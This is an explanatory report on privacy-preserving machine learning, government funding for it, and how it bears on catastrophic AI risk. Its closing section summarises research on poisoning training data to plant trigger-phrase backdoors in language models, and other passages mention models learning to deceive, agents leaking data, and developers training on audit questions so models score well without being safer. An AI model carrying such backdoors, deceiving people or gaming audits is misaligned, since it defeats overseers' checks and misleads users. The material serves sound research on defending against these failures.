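# Privacy-preserving machine learning funding and its bearing on catastrophic AI risk

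## What privacy-preserving machine learning protects, and against whom

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a family of methods for training, running or studying AI models without exposing the data, or sometimes the model, to people who should not see it. Governments fund research on these methods, usually under the heading of "trustworthy AI", which also covers safety, robustness and fairness. The research can fall under that heading whether or not it has any bearing on the worst harms AI might cause.

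A model learns from examples called training data, such as web pages, medical scans or emails. Training adjusts a very long list of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on those examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. When a user types a question, a computer combines it with the weights to produce an output, such as a paragraph of text. A developer who distributes the weights does not include the training data, but the weights contain traces of that data, some of which can appear in the output.

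### Who might learn what from whom

A user who can only query a model may still learn about people in its training data. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several ways to do this. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, often by exploiting models' smaller errors on examples they trained on. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record is in it reveals their diagnosis. Data reconstruction recovers the content of a record. Property inference targets facts about the whole dataset, such as the share of examples with a sensitive attribute.

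Training can also expose data to whoever gathers it. If ten hospitals pool their scans on one company's server, the company can read the scans, even if the finished model reveals nothing about them. After training, when someone types a confidential question into a model that runs on another party's computer, that party can read the question.

A developer that lets an outside evaluator test an unreleased model risks having the weights stolen, which may have cost a great deal to produce. Even without copying the weights, the evaluator could infer parts of the model's design or weights from its answers to many queries, an attack called model extraction. NIST treats model extraction mostly as a step toward other attacks, since an attacker who has the weights can mount stronger ones.

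The evaluator may also want to hide the test from the developer. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that a company which sees an audit's questions can train its model on them, so that the model does well without being any safer. Some questions are sensitive in themselves. A government testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may not want to reveal which steps it considers dangerous.

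The table sets the main techniques against these leaks. Its last four rows together make up what researchers call secure computation.

| Technique | What it does | Leak it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation outputs | A user learning about a person in the training data |
| Data deletion (one meaning of "machine unlearning") | Makes a model behave as if its training had never included certain records | A user learning about a person in the training data |
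| Federated learning | Trains one model across many data holders, who share model updates and keep their data | A server learning about a data holder |
| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted data without decrypting it | A server learning about a data holder or a user |
| Multi-party computation | Lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its own input secret | A server learning about a data holder; an evaluator and a developer learning each other's secrets |
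| Secure enclave | Seals off part of a processor so that the machine's owner cannot read its contents | An evaluator learning about a model; a developer learning about a test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else | An evaluator learning about a model |

These techniques are not interchangeable. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes input privacy, which lets someone process information without being able to read it, from output privacy, which stops the recipient of a result from working out the inputs. Federated learning, encryption and enclaves provide input privacy, while differential privacy provides output privacy. A model that ten hospitals train by federated learning alone can therefore still repeat a patient's details to a user, and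 a company that applies differential privacy to a pooled dataset can still read the data. NIST notes that differential privacy protects the training data but gives no guarantee against extraction of the model, a limit that matters for AI companies.

Secrecy also makes information harder to verify. Bluemke and colleagues use the example of a driver's license. A bartender only needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but also sees the customer's height and eye colour, because the bartender can't trust the stated age without seeing the card. Similarly, someone who receives a file cannot tell whether the sender altered it first. An overseer with access to everything could check, but would then know more than anyone else and need oversight too. Privacy-preserving tools therefore include methods of verification. For example, an auditor who has examined a model would want evidence that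 the public is using that model and not a later substitute, and the developer would want to provide it without publishing the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle do this, as can attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code it is running.

Most of these tools predate AI agents, systems that read email, book travel and operate other software on a person's behalf. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft list published in October 2026 by MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its performance benchmarks. The consortium describes the risk as moving "from what a model knows to what it does". An agent may send private information to another program while the answer on the user's screen looks harmless. Differential privacy during training does not protect an email that the agent forwards, because the email was never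 training data. The draft proposes data minimization, meaning that an agent should use only the data the user's task requires, and MLCommons hopes to have tests for it in 2027. NIST (2026) has also announced a report focused on attacks on agents. The report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is a draft successor to NIST's attack taxonomy and is open for comment until December 18, 2026.

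### What governments mean by "trustworthy AI"

The US government's working definition comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that guide, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
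- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST is revising the framework, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces, but the list remains in use: Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, adopt it for a planned guide to AI in critical infrastructure. (Readers of recent NIST documents will find "super intelligence", or SI, where older ones had "artificial intelligence". The agency now uses the term for AI in general.)

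NIST lists privacy and safety separately, and their definitions have little in common. It describes privacy as the norms and practices that help safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. A safe system, in wording NIST borrows from an international standard, does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A developer can improve a system's privacy without changing its safety, or the reverse. NIST warns that characteristics on the list may also conflict, for example when a model that is easier to interpret is worse at protecting privacy, or when privacy techniques reduce accuracy because data are sparse.

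Funders have not always separated privacy research from safety research. *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)*, a 2024 call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), justified research on privacy technology partly by citing an executive order, then in force, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. *Trust Issues*, a study of NSF grants by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, divides trustworthy AI research into four clusters and puts privacy and "robustness/safety" in different ones. It also notes that terms such as "trustworthy AI" and "safe AI" have no precise definition, so people who add up spending on AI safety disagree about whether to include privacy grants.

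### Catastrophic risk, and four ways privacy work could affect it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The cause could be misuse, such as using a model to help make a pathogen, an accident in a system on which many lives depend, or a misaligned system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and can no longer correct. This definition is much narrower than NIST's idea of safety, which also covers a delivery robot that breaks a pedestrian's ankle. A leak of a million medical records would be a grave harm but not a catastrophic one in this sense.

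Work that stops information leaking could also make a catastrophe less likely by changing what a model knows or does, helping outsiders check a model, or limiting harmful use. But it could make one more likely if it makes powerful AI easier to build or harder to monitor.

Research that changes the information a model contains has the most direct claim to bear on catastrophic risk. A technique that can find or erase a stranger's phone number in a model's weights might also find or erase instructions for a weapon. Researchers use the word "unlearning" for both jobs. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), a study of AI developers in Europe, uses it in the privacy sense, to mean removing one user's contribution to the training data on request, without complete retraining. Safety researchers want capability removal, which means making a model unable to help with a dangerous task. That is a different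 job, because a person's record is an identifiable item, whereas skill in, say, handling viruses may draw on thousands of documents, many of them harmless on their own. Differential privacy has the same problem because it limits the influence of any one record. NIST cites several papers in which it failed to hide facts about whole groups within the training data, so there is little reason to expect it to hide a dangerous fact that many documents repeat.

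Helping outsiders check a model contributes less directly, but the obstacle it addresses is well documented. Beers and Toner describe how companies turn researchers away over users' privacy, security and intellectual property, and how the studies that do go ahead tend to need long legal agreements, a visit to a secure facility or tight limits on the questions. They argue that privacy technology is now mature enough that these concerns are no longer conclusive grounds for refusal. That may be right, but companies still don't have to grant access. In the deployments Beers and Toner describe, the model's owner kept the right to approve or deny every question, and they suggest legislation as a backstop. Testing also lowers the risk only if someone acts on a bad result.

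If a model is known or suspected to be dangerous, secure computation could limit harmful use without keeping the model completely secret. Bluemke and colleagues observe that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no technical means of preventing dangerous uses. Secure computation could instead let researchers run approved computations on the model without being able to copy it. For an especially sensitive model, the developer could divide control among several parties, so that nothing runs unless they agree. Bluemke and colleagues also suggest that a company could monitor a model's outputs for violations of its rules without reading anyone's private conversations, for example in a therapy app. These were proposals when they wrote in 2023, and they said the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for wide use.

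Funding privacy technology could backfire, because much of it exists so that people can use data they would otherwise have to leave alone. NSF's call for proposals lists "training powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models" among the intended uses. If hospitals, banks and agencies can safely share data they now withhold, developers will have more to train on. That is the aim for a model that reads mammograms, but more data could add to the danger from a general-purpose model near the limit of what its developers can control. How much it adds depends on whether a lack of such data was limiting the model.

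Privacy can also make misuse harder to detect. *We are not Future-ready* lists private inference, which protects what users type into a model, among the ways to reduce privacy risk. It protects a patient asking about a diagnosis, but it would also protect someone asking how to make a pathogen more contagious. A provider that cannot read these requests has to rely on the model's refusals or on the kind of private monitoring that Bluemke and colleagues propose.

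Much privacy research will do none of these things. NIST recounts that the US Census Bureau used differential privacy in its 2020 release after a large study of how outsiders could reconstruct people's data from published statistics. That protects the people who filled in the forms, but it is hard to see how it raises or lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Other research will have effects in both directions. An enclave can make a model easier to check by keeping the developer's weights from an evaluator, but it can also make misuse harder to see by keeping a customer's prompts from the developer. The hardware may be identical, so a grant to improve it would fund both uses.

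## Public funding for privacy research in AI, and how much there is

Governments seldom publish a figure for privacy research in AI. They report spending on AI and on cybersecurity, and a grant for privacy-preserving machine learning can fall under either heading. In the United States, outsiders can attempt their own count because the National Science Foundation (NSF) keeps a public database of its grants. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) did this for fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and estimated that privacy's share of AI grant money in NSF's computing directorate had grown from almost nothing to about 5 percent.

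### Counting grants by hand

The Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) directorate is NSF's main funder of AI research. FAS searched the database for CISE grants that matched any of a list of terms, such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "natural language processing". The search returned about 1,000 grants for each year. Many had little to do with AI, because FAS preferred including irrelevant grants to missing relevant ones. FAS then randomly selected 100 grants from each year, for a total of 500.

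The researchers read each grant's title and abstract and sorted it by its main purpose. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. Two more covered grants to make AI more capable and grants to apply existing AI in other fields. The researchers excluded grants that were not about AI, then calculated each category's share of the remaining money.

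Robustness, meaning reliability on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, received about 6 percent of the AI money over the five years. Interpretability and fairness received about 2 percent each. The four categories together received between 10 and 15 percent in most years, with no clear trend. Their share over the whole period was about 18 percent if grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim are included. Only privacy clearly grew, from the smallest of the four in 2018 to the largest in 2022, with the increase appearing around fiscal year 2020. FAS could not determine the cause.

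In the summary of its study, FAS reports that privacy's share rose from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, but in the body it reports a rise from under 1 percent to over 6 percent. Only the final figures conflict, since 0.1 percent is also under 1 percent.

The small sample is a bigger problem than the discrepancy. If 60 of a year's 100 abstracts concerned AI and the grants were all the same size, 6 percent of the money would be three or four grants. With four privacy grants out of 60, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 2 percent to about 16 percent. The 2018 share of 0.1 percent implies a single very small grant, since one grant of average size among 60 would have been 1.7 percent of the money.

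Chance alone could produce a rise from one grant to four. Five grants divided at random between two samples of equal size would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. The growth is more believable because it appeared around 2020 and not only in the final year, but the samples are too small to measure how large it was.

Grants also differ greatly in size, which makes shares of money even less stable. According to R&D World's *NSF Announces $78.2 Million to Support Frontiers of Cybersecurity, Privacy Research* (2018), NSF's security and privacy program funded more than 225 projects that year. One of them, the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, led by Penn State University, received $10 million, while the others averaged about $300,000. If the 60 AI grants in a sample averaged $500,000, replacing one with a $10 million award would put a quarter of the year's money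 into a single project. The Penn State center worked on defending models against manipulated inputs, so it would have raised the share for robustness. A privacy center of the same size would have raised the share for privacy instead.

The method also misses some research that could matter for catastrophic risk. FAS searched for AI terms, so a grant to improve secure enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs would not appear unless it mentioned AI. FAS asks readers to treat all its numbers as rough estimates that depend on individual judgment.

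### What later figures show

The last grants FAS counted date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the study describes funding before the boom in large language models. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* puts CISE's AI spending in fiscal 2024 at $342 million. If privacy research still received the 5 to 6 percent that FAS found, it would have received roughly $17 million to $21 million that year, but the share could easily have changed.

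Newer official categories don't show how much funding goes to privacy research in AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) sorts federal computing research into 12 areas, with separate ones for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Cyber Security and Privacy", so a reader cannot tell how much money went to work that belongs in both. NSF has a tool built on BERT, an early language model, that sorts grant proposals into budget areas, including "Trustworthy AI". It could make a count like FAS's much easier to repeat, but the "Trustworthy AI" category would still mix privacy with robustness and fairness.

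The budgets of individual programs are firmer, though few of them fund only privacy.

| Program | Money | Privacy's part | Main reason for funding privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (US) | $10.4 million over three years | All of it, though some projects may not involve AI | Making sensitive data usable; US leadership |
| SaTC 2.0 (US) | $60 million a year expected | One topic among many | Trust in computer systems that face attack |
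| SecureAI call (EU) | €21.2 million | One of three aims | Protecting AI systems in sensitive settings |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million over five years | A major aim, with no separate budget | Data sharing and trust in the digital economy |
| AI safety research program (Canada) | C$27 million, 2024 to 2029 | Part of one project among the first ten | Safety of AI models |

### Using data that people would otherwise withhold

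Funders most often say they support privacy technology because it lets people use sensitive data. NSF's *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice* (2024) invited researchers to develop a technique for a particular use, build a complete system for sharing data, or produce tools and test environments for others. One of its examples combines multi-party computation with differential privacy so that several institutions can train a model to detect financial fraud without showing one another their records.

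NSF expected to make 26 awards worth $23 million, but announced $10.4 million for 10 teams. That is about $3.5 million a year, spread across fields that include health care, transportation, agriculture and cybersecurity. NSF called this an inaugural investment, so more may follow. Some of the money may come from NSF's partners, which include the chip companies Intel and Broadcom and two other parts of the federal government.

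When NSF launched the program in 2024, it stressed that the program responded to President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. When NSF announced the awards, it stressed American leadership and competitiveness instead. The same official, Erwin Gianchandani, spoke for the program both times and promised each time that it would help people "harness the power and insights of data". The list of techniques also hardly changed. The program's practical purpose seems to have changed less under the new government than its connection to AI safety did.

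In the call, NSF singled out confidential computing, which relies on secure enclaves, as a promising way to protect data from end to end. Intel and VMware (now owned by Broadcom) were especially interested in using it to create a "verifiable chain of trust". An evaluator testing a secret model would need something similar, but NSF asked for systems that protect people's data, with uses such as personalized medicine and traffic management.

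In Europe, legal compliance is a more prominent reason for the funding. The European Union funded TRUMPET, a project on federated learning for cancer hospitals, through a 2021 cybersecurity call. *Improving data privacy in federated learning through novel methods*, an entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS, explains why the original technique was not enough. Whoever runs the server that combines the hospitals' updates might try to learn about their patients, and an attacker might identify individuals from the updates themselves. TRUMPET's nine partners set out to build a platform with stronger privacy guarantees than the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires. They also planned a tool for certifying that federated learning systems comply with the GDPR. If they succeed, researchers will be able to study cancer data that hospitals could not previously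 share across borders.

None of these funders gives catastrophic risk as a reason for funding this work, though a method for protecting patients' scans might later help protect a model's weights.

### Defending computer systems against attack

Other programs treat privacy as a part of security, which brings it closer to work on the safety of AI systems. The largest is NSF's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace*, known as SaTC 2.0. NSF expects to spend $60 million a year on about 75 awards, about 60 for research and 15 for education. A research project can receive up to $1.2 million over at most four years. In 2018, NSF announced $78.2 million in new projects under the program's predecessor, so the new version appears to be smaller even before adjusting for inflation.

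SaTC 2.0 has five broad topics, and privacy-preserving machine learning is an example under one of them, "Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence". The same topic includes attacks on AI systems, attackers' use of AI, and the use of AI to detect attacks. Secure enclaves, cryptography and other privacy technologies appear under other topics. NSF therefore spends far less than the $60 million on privacy in AI through this program, but counting only the AI topic could miss relevant work on hardware or cryptography.

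NSF justifies the program on the grounds that people cannot rely on computer systems unless they have confidence in their security, privacy and resilience, especially against malicious attackers. The harms it wants to prevent range from the theft of personal data to the disruption of critical infrastructure and threats to life. Some of these could be catastrophic, but NSF does not ask applicants to concentrate on the worst cases.

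NSF will not fund proposals that focus mainly on developing offensive techniques, particularly if the work could damage existing systems. This rule matters for research on training-data extraction, in which someone recovers a model's training examples by querying it. NSF does invite research on attacks against AI, so a study of extraction could qualify, but applicants would be wise to explain how it helps defenders.

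The EU has gone further in putting privacy and robustness in the same projects. *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems*, a page by the Dutch government's enterprise agency RVO, describes an EU funding call named SecureAI that was open from March to September 2026. It offers €21.2 million to four or five projects, roughly €4 million to €5 million each, for about three years. The EU wants models that withstand hostile inputs and better ways to detect manipulated training data. It also wants "Private AI", meaning ways to train and run models in environments that protect privacy, particularly for governments and businesses. Federated learning could be one way to do this.

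There is a technical reason to study these subjects together. An attacker can "poison" a model by slipping harmful examples into its training data, for instance to make it misbehave when given a secret phrase. The usual defense is to inspect the data, which is harder when privacy technology hides it. A team that works on both problems is more likely to notice when solving one makes the other worse.

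ELSA, an EU-funded network for research on safe and secure AI, has the same combination among its main goals. Its CORDIS entry lists "private and robust collaborative learning at scale" as one of three grand challenges, alongside certifying that systems are robust and keeping humans meaningfully involved in decisions. The network has separate research programs on privacy and on technical robustness and safety. Its stated aims are to strengthen European leadership and remove obstacles to deploying AI. Its six areas of application include health, autonomous driving and cybersecurity, so "safe" here includes protection from many harms short of catastrophe.

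The label "trustworthy AI" can be broader still. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many of these grants, presented six projects under that label in *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026). One, TRUMAN, protects AI systems against threats to security, privacy and fairness. Another, TURING, builds generative models of physical systems, such as turbulence and weather. It would be badly wrong to count every project under the label as privacy research, or as safety research.

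### Privacy money inside AI safety programs

In June 2022, IMDA, the government body that oversees Singapore's digital industries, announced a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, with S$50 million from IMDA and the National Research Foundation (IMDA, 2022). The center was to fund research on "trust technologies", which covered both privacy-enhancing technologies and tools for testing and explaining AI, so its privacy funding is hard to separate from its other AI funding. It would also help companies turn the research into products, train 100 specialists and give businesses a place to test solutions to data-sharing problems. On the day of the launch, IMDA signed an agreement with a Canadian center to develop privacy technology for data that crosses borders.

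The government later designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The center still lists as its funding source the S$50 million grant, which began in October 2022 and was to last five years. It now describes AI safety as one of the trust technologies it works on. A grant made largely to support data sharing therefore also funds the AI Safety Institute.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute does work that the original privacy program would not obviously have included. It says it tests whether models remain safe and reliable in different languages, and that it studies AI agents. With South Korea's institute, it has tested whether agents leak data during routine tasks, which concerns both privacy and whether agents stay within their proper limits. The published totals do not show how much of the S$50 million goes to each kind of work, so a spending tally could reasonably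 include part of the money, but the share would be a guess.

Canada funds a little privacy research through an AI safety program. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal department, lists a C$27 million grant that runs from November 2024 to March 2029. The grant supports research at CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, on behalf of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that the program would begin with known and emerging risks and leave possible threats to human survival for later. But CIFAR says the program addresses both short- and long-term risks from the most advanced systems.

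CIFAR's first ten AI safety Catalyst Grants were worth C$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). One went to Mijung Park of the University of British Columbia, who studies diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. Park's project aims to stop models from producing sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable content and from memorizing private information such as social security numbers. Park plans to develop ways to remove the problematic data from the model.

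Of the grants described here, this one most clearly connects data deletion to control over what a model can do. Its relevance to catastrophic risk is still modest, since unsuitable images are far from a catastrophe. Other grants in the same group address that risk more directly, including Yoshua Bengio's work on a system to monitor AI agents and Alán Aspuru-Guzik's on safety controls for automated chemistry laboratories.

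The program spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Park's grant was about 4 percent of that, and only part of the grant was for privacy. In February 2026, CIFAR added four projects on AI alignment, each with C$165,000 for a year, as part of an international effort led by the UK's AI Security Institute (CIFAR, 2026).

Checking secret models is not the stated reason for any of these programs' funding of privacy research. Funding closer to that purpose has come from a philanthropic grant to OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, and a project of the British research agency ARIA.

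### US budgets and priorities since 2025

The Trump administration has tried to cut NSF deeply while protecting its AI funding. For fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, NSF requested $3.9 billion, 57 percent less than in 2024. Funding for CISE, its computing directorate, would have fallen from $989 million to $346 million, while NSF's total AI funding would have risen slightly, from $636 million to $655 million.

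In 2024, NSF's CISE directorate had $647 million for work outside AI. The request would have cut that by roughly 90 percent, to about $62 million, while cutting the directorate's AI research by 17 percent. A privacy project that NSF counted as AI would have had a much better chance of keeping its funding than a project on general cryptography, even if both were useful for checking AI models.

Congress rejected the cuts and kept NSF's funding at about its previous level, according to a George Mason University guide to the federal budget. AIMBE (2026), an institute for medical and biological engineering, gives the final figure as $8.75 billion. But NSF made 21 percent fewer awards in fiscal 2025, 8,377 by AIMBE's count. AAU, an association of research universities, cites about 8,650, which was still the lowest number since 1985. AAU also found that NSF had made 2,179 grants so far in the next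 year, compared with 3,744 at the same point the year before.

NSF has also shifted money between its directorates. *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026) compares the agency's spending in 2024 and 2026. Spending by the directorate for technology and innovation, which leads Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice, grew by 46 percent, from $618 million to $901 million. Combined spending by the six older research directorates, including CISE, fell by 16 percent. Each directorate's spending fell by more than 5 percent, although Congress had said none should. The shift may favor projects that apply existing privacy technology over the more basic research that SaTC supports. It does not guarantee more money for privacy, because the technology directorate has many other programs and must give a large part of its budget to small businesses.

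The official purpose of AI research has also changed. The National Science and Technology Council's 2026 report describes federal AI research as a way to "achieve U.S. global dominance in AI", improve competitiveness and strengthen national security. It covers research on AI security and resilience, so work on protecting models could do well under these priorities. Privacy researchers may have to present their work as security research, or as a way to get more data, to compete for the same money.

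In September 2026 NSF's acting director, Brian Stone, set out how the agency would follow the White House's new science plan. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Radical Changes to NSF Initiatives* (2026), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, objected that Stone had no authority to make such radical changes without Congress. The committee's Democrats said the plan would take money from programs Congress had approved, but did not say whether privacy programs were among them.

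Budgets for fiscal 2027 are still unsettled. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) makes AI one of two "Frontier Initiatives", with quantum information science. The table of contents has no heading for privacy, though SaTC remains on the list of agency-wide investments. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported in July that the White House expected total federal research funding to decline in 2027 despite the new money for AI. Senators have since proposed a modest increase for NSF, unlike the House, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, and Congress faces a funding deadline on December 11. NSF's listing for *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace* (2024), updated in October 2026, still lists $60 million in funding, with the next proposals due January 25, 2027.

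## Differential privacy: limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy can limit the output of a simple computation, such as counting a town's residents, or a complicated one, such as training a language model, where the output is the model's weights.

### The definition

A differentially private computation has to involve chance, so running it twice on the same data can give different results. Let A be a training procedure of this kind, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset with one record changed. Let S be any set of possible models, such as all those that would complete a certain sentence with a certain patient's diagnosis. In the standard definition, which Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, also use, A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and S,

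Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, the probability of any outcome with the record is at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ. ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for rare cases that break the limit.

At ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Suppose a model trained without a patient's record would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right diagnosis by luck. Training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in 1,000. An attacker who starts out 50 percent sure that the record was in the training data can become at most 88 percent sure. This is a worst-case limit, which holds however much the attacker already knows and however much computing power they have.

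### Training a model with differential privacy

In ordinary training, a computer takes a batch of examples and works out a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers giving the direction and distance to move each weight so that the model does better on that example. The computer moves the weights according to the average gradient, then repeats the process with another batch. The usual private version, DP-SGD, adds three precautions. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe it roughly as follows:

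1. Pick a batch of examples, usually at random.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and "clip" it, shrinking any gradient longer than a fixed limit down to that limit.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number in the average.
4. Update the weights and return to step 1.
5. Keep account of the privacy budget that all the steps together have spent.

Clipping comes before the noise because noise can only hide a contribution whose maximum size is known. The accounting depends on the amount of noise, the batch size, the dataset size and the number of steps. Developers usually choose ε first, then use software to compute the least noise that keeps the whole run within it.

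Larger batches help because the noise only has to be large enough to hide one example, however many the batch contains. If the batch is ten times larger, the same noise distorts the average a tenth as much. But larger batches require more computation and more data.

Many developers avoid most of this expense by using differential privacy only in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a model that completes programmers' code. The guarantee then covers only the smaller dataset, so the model may still repeat what it learned earlier from the web.

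### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start. At its release in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with such a guarantee. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about 1 in 9 billion.

The "record" in this guarantee is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), not a person or a document. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and sometimes joined short documents together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. The full protection therefore applies to a person only if their information is confined to one sequence, and it is much weaker for someone who appears on hundreds of web pages.

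Google planned the training using the scaling laws of McKenna and colleagues, which predict how well a private model will perform for a given privacy budget and amount of data and computation. McKenna and colleagues trained small language models, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise. They found that the best model for a given amount of computation is typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without. Beyond a certain point, more computation hardly helps unless the developer also has more data or accepts weaker privacy. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point came at a model size of only 114 million weights.

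McKenna and colleagues suggested training a model with a billion weights on data from a billion people, with an ε of about 10. Google reached ε = 2 partly because it treated each sequence, rather than each person, as one record, which gave it about 13 billion records. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, or some 50,000 tokens per weight, compared with 20 under a common rule for ordinary training.

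The resulting model was about as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages from Sinha and colleagues.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

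In return, Google could not detect any memorization of training text in VaultGemma, whereas every earlier Gemma model showed some.

The largest loss in the table is in factual knowledge. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported about 40 percent of VaultGemma's claims and 50 percent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 did as well as VaultGemma, even though the articles in the test were written after GPT-2's release. The private model made false claims in place of facts it had failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise flattens the model's predictions, which makes wrong words more likely.

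*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that after private fine-tuning at ε = 5, nobody could extract planted text from any of four models, however often the text was repeated in the tests. But the models also became worse at their tasks, some much more than others.

A model as capable as GPT-2 poses no catastrophic threat, whether or not it was trained privately. The most capable models are far larger than VaultGemma, and the scaling laws suggest that training one of them privately would require enormous amounts of data or leave it much less capable. A developer competing to build the best model has little reason to accept either.

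### From one record to many

Even if differential privacy added no overhead, a guarantee about one record would help only with dangers that come from a single record. For example, one document might contain a missing step in making a weapon, and a privately trained model would be unlikely to learn it. But a developer who knew about the document could delete it without making the model worse at anything else. Differential privacy would be useful for dangerous documents that nobody had noticed, though the model would also lose harmless rare facts.

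Most dangerous knowledge comes from many documents, and a model trained with differential privacy can still learn what those documents have in common. It can also learn bad dispositions that many training examples reinforce. If training rewards a model for deceiving people in thousands of different exercises, removing any one exercise would change very little, so limiting the influence of each one would not prevent the model from learning to deceive.

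The definition does imply something about groups of records, and the argument is short. Suppose two datasets differ in k records. Change the records one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, and so on up to D_k, each differing from the last in one record. Ignoring δ for now, the definition applies to every link:

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[A(D_k) ∈ S]

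So a procedure with budget ε for one record has budget kε for a group of k records. The allowance also grows, from δ to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Because the budget is in an exponent, the guarantee weakens very quickly as the group grows. At ε = 2, the factor is 7.4 for one record, 55 for two and about 22,000 for five. If a bad outcome had a one in a million chance without the group's records, the formula no longer limits its probability once the group reaches seven records. At VaultGemma's settings, the allowance alone exceeds 1 at 13 records.

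An attacker who poisons the training data, for instance by putting harmful examples on the web, can easily exceed these numbers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how many poisoned documents are needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The poisoned documents contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. An attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

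The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the poison enough to stop the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

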